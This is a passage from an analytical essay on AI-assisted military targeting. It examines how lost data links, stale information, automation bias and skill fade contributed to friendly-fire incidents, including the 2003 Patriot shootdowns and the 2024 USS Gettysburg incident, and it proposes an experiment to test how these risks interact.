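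The reply is that a decision gains little from speed if nobody can check it. Defense One interprets the Minab strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have so little time for review that mistakes will follow. Checks also protect an army's own soldiers. In a letter about the directive's rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations.

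The objection is strong for vehicles, which can move, but weak for buildings such as the school in Minab, which would have been in the same place a day later. O'Connor reports that by July Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, so hitting each fixed site minutes sooner had not won the war. A long war also leaves time to correct a database. According to Harper, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a September conference that the department has underestimated how long wars last and must prepare for fights of up to 180 days.

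Armies could therefore require the full set of checks for fixed sites and a much shorter set for targets that are about to move. For the vehicle under the trees, the shorter set might require a recent picture, the time it was taken, and one person to look at it before seeing the label. The gun crew could also look at the picture, which would take about thirty seconds, including twenty to send it over a busy radio net.

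## How lost links and over-reliance affect each other

When the radio net fails, the gun crew still has the label "launcher" on its tablet but can no longer receive a picture of the vehicle, the easiest way to check the label. The crew may also assume it is safe because the screen shows no new warnings, mistake old data for current data, and have forgotten how to work without the tablet. Experiments and wartime cases support parts of this account, though most involve older systems without machine learning.

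### A quiet screen

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a launcher is hiding in a wood near a gun crew. When the link works, software at headquarters detects nine out of ten such launchers and alerts the crew. If the link is working and no alert comes, the chance of a launcher falls to about 1 per cent (0.01 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.011). If the link is down, no alert can arrive, so the chance stays at 10 per cent. A crew that doesn't know the link is down underestimates the danger by a factor of about nine.

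How soon the crew notices a failed link depends on how often it normally receives data. A map on which friendly units move every ten seconds visibly freezes when the link fails. Launcher alerts are much rarer. If they arrive at random, twice a day on average, a crew with a perfect link still has a 61 per cent chance of getting none in six hours (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61), so six hours without an alert are little reason to suspect a failure.

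Jovchevski and colleagues count a system's silence as a cue that people can follow, as they follow an alert. Students in the 1999 cockpit experiment followed that cue when they missed events that their aid failed to announce. Soldiers can also overlook a bad link, as one jammed unit did at Ivy Mass. No study has shown a frontline unit making both mistakes at once, so the combination is still conjecture. Guarding against it would take little effort, because a tablet can show in a corner of the map when it last had contact with headquarters.

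### A Patriot battery in Kuwait, 2003

The clearest case of a crew with nothing to check its computer against comes from the invasion of Iraq. The US Army's Patriot system uses a radar and computer to track objects in the air, classify them and guide missiles towards them. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, while a nearby Patriot battery watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles.

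The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry's findings. The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the screen showed it heading straight for the battery's crew. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, within their rules for self-defence, and killed both airmen.

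The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types found worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. The inquiry thought they should have covered only the types Iraq was known to have. It said that the crew was fully trained, but that the training used generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

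The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, and the battery could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft, and it listed the battery's isolation as a contributory factor.

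Isolation may also have kept the crew from receiving the codes for a second, unencrypted identification query that all coalition aircraft used. It is less certain that the codes would have saved the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display, and such a failure could have stopped the aircraft from answering either query.

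The inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures, and that it might have taken a different route if planners had considered the positions of the Patriot batteries when writing those procedures. An early press account, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), had put some of the blame on the airmen, reporting that the Tornado had apparently failed to return through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft.

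It is debatable whether the crew showed automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the Patriot shootdowns as examples, but they also argue that the term applies only when a person has contrary evidence within reach. This crew could have watched the track for a few more seconds or asked the neighbouring battery, though its training discouraged delay, but it had no air picture to check. A crew that loses a link can therefore make the same error out of ignorance that it would otherwise have made out of bias. As in the earlier launcher example, a crew that loses its second source faces far more false alarms, however careful it is.

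*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) examines the shootdown using a theory developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT. In this theory, any controller, human or machine, acts on a model of the situation, and feedback keeps the model accurate. According to the theory, most accidents happen when the model no longer matches the situation, which can occur even if no part breaks. The Patriot computer applied its criteria correctly and the crew followed their rules, but both had the wrong model of what was in the sky.

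### The second shootdown had a working link

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. This time the link to battalion worked, and the order that led to the pilot's death came over it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the sequence of events. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied both shootdowns for the Army.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted to review any launch before it happened, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The tactical director at battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its missile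 found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent target.

Better communications would have given the first crew more evidence. In the second case, people could communicate but misunderstood what the software would do next. Repairing an army's links without changing its training would therefore address only one of the two risks.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and that none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, so if the system mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board called the operating protocol largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and warned that a battery "can be very much alone" on the battlefield.

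Kahn and colleagues point out that official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that operational tests had already revealed the classification errors, but the information was never added to operators' training. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise traces the shootdowns to the way the military buys and develops software. On this view, the crews inherited mistakes others had made years earlier, and a missing radio removed one of the last chances to catch them.

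### A battery change in Afghanistan, 2001

A device can also replace a correct value with a wrong one that looks just as trustworthy. On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on US Special Forces and Afghan fighters on a hill north of Kandahar. With them was Hamid Karzai, whom Afghan leaders named interim prime minister the same day. The bomb killed three US soldiers. *Defense Department Report, December 5* gave the Pentagon's first count of Afghans killed as five, but the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* later put the number at about 25.

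Loeb's Washington Post article *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (2002) reconstructs the error. An Air Force controller on the ground was using a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the position of a Taliban outpost. Minutes earlier, the controller had calculated it in degrees, minutes and seconds for a Navy jet. The B-52 crew needed decimal degrees, so the controller calculated it again, and had recorded the new result when the receiver's battery died. With a fresh battery, the receiver came back on showing its own location, as its makers had programmed it to do, and the controller read out those coordinates.

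The wrong coordinates would have looked much like the right ones. Lt. Col. David Fox, who commanded the Special Forces battalion and was on the hill, told Frontline's *Friendly Fire* that the bomb fell about two kilometres short. Two kilometres north or south is only 0.018 degrees of latitude, so a hypothetical target at 31.750 degrees would become 31.768, with only the last two digits changed. Comparing the result with the earlier calculation wouldn't have been easy either, because 31.750 degrees is 31 degrees 45 minutes in the other format.

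This explanation comes from unnamed defence officials, and the two newspapers may have spoken to the same people. Both published before the military investigation was finished. Gen. Tommy Franks, who ran the war, suspected bad coordinates but told Frontline, "I'm not sure that's what caused it". Time's *The Curse of 'Friendly Fire'* later repeated the battery story as fact. The explanation fits what witnesses saw and is probably right.

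The receiver contained no AI, and the radio link to the bomber worked. The case therefore shows only that a trained person under stress may pass on a default value as if it were a measurement. Someone could make the same mistake with a tablet that restarts during an outage and reloads yesterday's launcher symbols, if the symbols have no expiry time. A simple safeguard against the Afghan error is software that compares the target with the sender's own position and, if the two are dangerously close, requires a second confirmation before sending the request.

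### The Gettysburg, 2024

Investigators found degraded links, stale data and over-reliance together when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 and nearly hit another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network that connects ships and fighters, had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks beforehand, with regular outages. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists further faults, including out-of-date video from the identification system and identifications that didn't match the shared track picture.

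Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigators also criticised over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they considered wrong given the "totality of information" available to the crew. If they were right, the Gettysburg's crew had more contrary evidence available than the battery in Kuwait did, and automation bias describes the crew's error better than the battery's.

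It is harder to say that the bad links made the over-reliance worse. The ship had rejoined its carrier group only three days before the shootdown, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and it took no part in planning that night's mission. Any of these problems could have led to the mistake, and a single investigation can't separate their effects.

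Such shootdowns continue. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that Kuwaiti air defences hit three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that an American aircraft brought down an F-16 on 4 December. The investigation into the F-16 shootdown has only begun, so nobody can yet say whether a link, a screen or a pilot caused it.

### Skills that fade while the system works

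A gun crew that always gets its targets from a tablet has little reason to practise plotting them on paper. The crew needs that skill only when the tablet fails, which happens less often as the network improves.

A more reliable network can make each outage more harmful, because crews get less practice working without it. Suppose an older network fails on 20 days a year, and on each of those days the crew works out ten targets by hand and gets one wrong. That makes 20 errors a year. A better network fails on only two days, but the crew is out of practice and gets four of its ten targets wrong each day, which makes eight errors a year. The better network reduces total errors, but each outage now causes four times as many errors as before, and an enemy with a jammer can choose when an outage happens. These numbers are invented, because armies haven't published how quickly such skills fade.

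There is good evidence that people lose skills they don't use. Kahn and colleagues describe how automation has made airliners much safer but given pilots fewer occasions to take control in difficult conditions. An Army briefing on the 2003 shootdowns, obtained by Government Executive, said that some of the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied" over 12 years. The briefing attributed this to training that concentrated on ballistic missiles, so automation wasn't necessarily the cause. Whatever the cause, a battery that had lost the air picture it received from outside had weaker skills to fall back on.

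Monitoring a machine is also a skill, and it is hard to maintain. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do it reliably, and thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require.

Simulators help, but instructors tend to rehearse failures they have already seen. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its courses and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in software tests, especially when events didn't follow the script, and that the Army had not made training much longer. It also moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

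The easiest remedy for crews with tablets is to work without them regularly. One morning a week would give a crew practice on about 50 days a year, more than either network in the example does, but it would take those mornings away from other training.

### Central control or local initiative

Shared data can change who makes decisions as well as the quality of those decisions. If a division commander uses the shared picture to choose targets for each gun, crews get used to waiting for instructions. When they lose contact, they keep waiting for approval, and the vehicle under the trees drives away while they try to reach someone who can give it.

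After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They needed specific approval for each launch, which often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what effect the delay would have had. Similar limits were still in force in 2017. Under that rule, a battery as isolated as the one in Kuwait could not shoot down friendly aircraft or defend against missiles, because it could not get approval to fire.

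The restriction was reasonable in a war with 41,000 friendly sorties and nine enemy missiles. It would be a poor rule against an enemy who jammed the radios and then fired hundreds of missiles. The right amount of central control therefore depends on how common real targets are, how much harm a mistaken shot would do, and how likely the link is to survive.

Defenders of shared data reply that it lets units spread out and act alone, because each already knows where its neighbours are and what the commander wants. The cavalry squadron that kept fighting without its connection in an early 2026 exercise supports their argument. But an exercise of a few days can't test the critics' concern, which is what commanders and crews get used to over years of good connections.

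Armies could settle much of this dispute with records they already have or could easily keep. They could count how often headquarters overrides or directly orders a small unit's fire missions, and measure how long units wait before acting when a link fails. The critics are right if both numbers rise in the years after a division receives NGC2, and the defenders are right if units act sooner than before.

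Some arrangements work under either philosophy. The 2003 Army briefing found that electronic identification had "low reliability" and recommended setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft in advance. These areas, like the boundaries that ground units agree on, stay valid without a link. The briefing also urged that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". Planners can use this advice, but it doesn't help a crew whose equipment is still being shipped.

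### A two-by-two test

The experiments on machine advice described earlier varied what people were told but never cut a link to headquarters. The Army's jamming exercises cut links but didn't vary what soldiers were told, and the published accounts don't record how often soldiers accepted wrong labels. To test whether the two risks make each other worse, researchers would have to vary both what people are told and whether they have a link to headquarters in the same experiment.

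Gun crews could work through simulated targets with and without AI labels, and with the link working or cut. Each crew would do all four combinations in random order, so that differences between crews don't distort the result. The software would mislabel some targets and miss some launchers. Without the labels, crews would still get the same drone pictures and radio reports. The table shows a possible result, with invented figures for the share of wrong decisions.

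| | Link working | Link cut |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 20% |
| With AI | 6% | 26% |

With the link working, AI lowers the error rate by 4 percentage points. Cutting the link raises it by 10 points for crews without AI. If the two effects simply added up, crews with AI and no link would make 16 per cent errors (10 − 4 + 10). They make 26, so the interaction is 10 points:

interaction = (26 − 20) − (6 − 10) = 10

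If the interaction were near zero, armies could treat the two risks separately. If it were negative, AI on the device would be protecting crews from the effects of a lost link, as makers of local models hope. To have a good chance of detecting a true interaction of 10 points, researchers would need about 400 independent decisions in each of the four conditions, or 1,600 in all. They would need more in practice because decisions by the same crew resemble one another, but 100 crews making 20 decisions each would be a sensible start.

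Small additions to the test would show which mechanism is at work. Researchers could cut the link without warning and show half of the crews the time since last contact. If those crews missed fewer launchers, the others had been taking a quiet screen to mean that the area was safe. Showing half of the crews the age of each label would test in the same way whether crews were relying on stale values. To measure the loss of skill, researchers would have to repeat the whole test with the same crews after six months of routine use.

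The test needs no live ammunition. The Army could run it during training that units would do anyway, using its outage-simulating box to cut the links.
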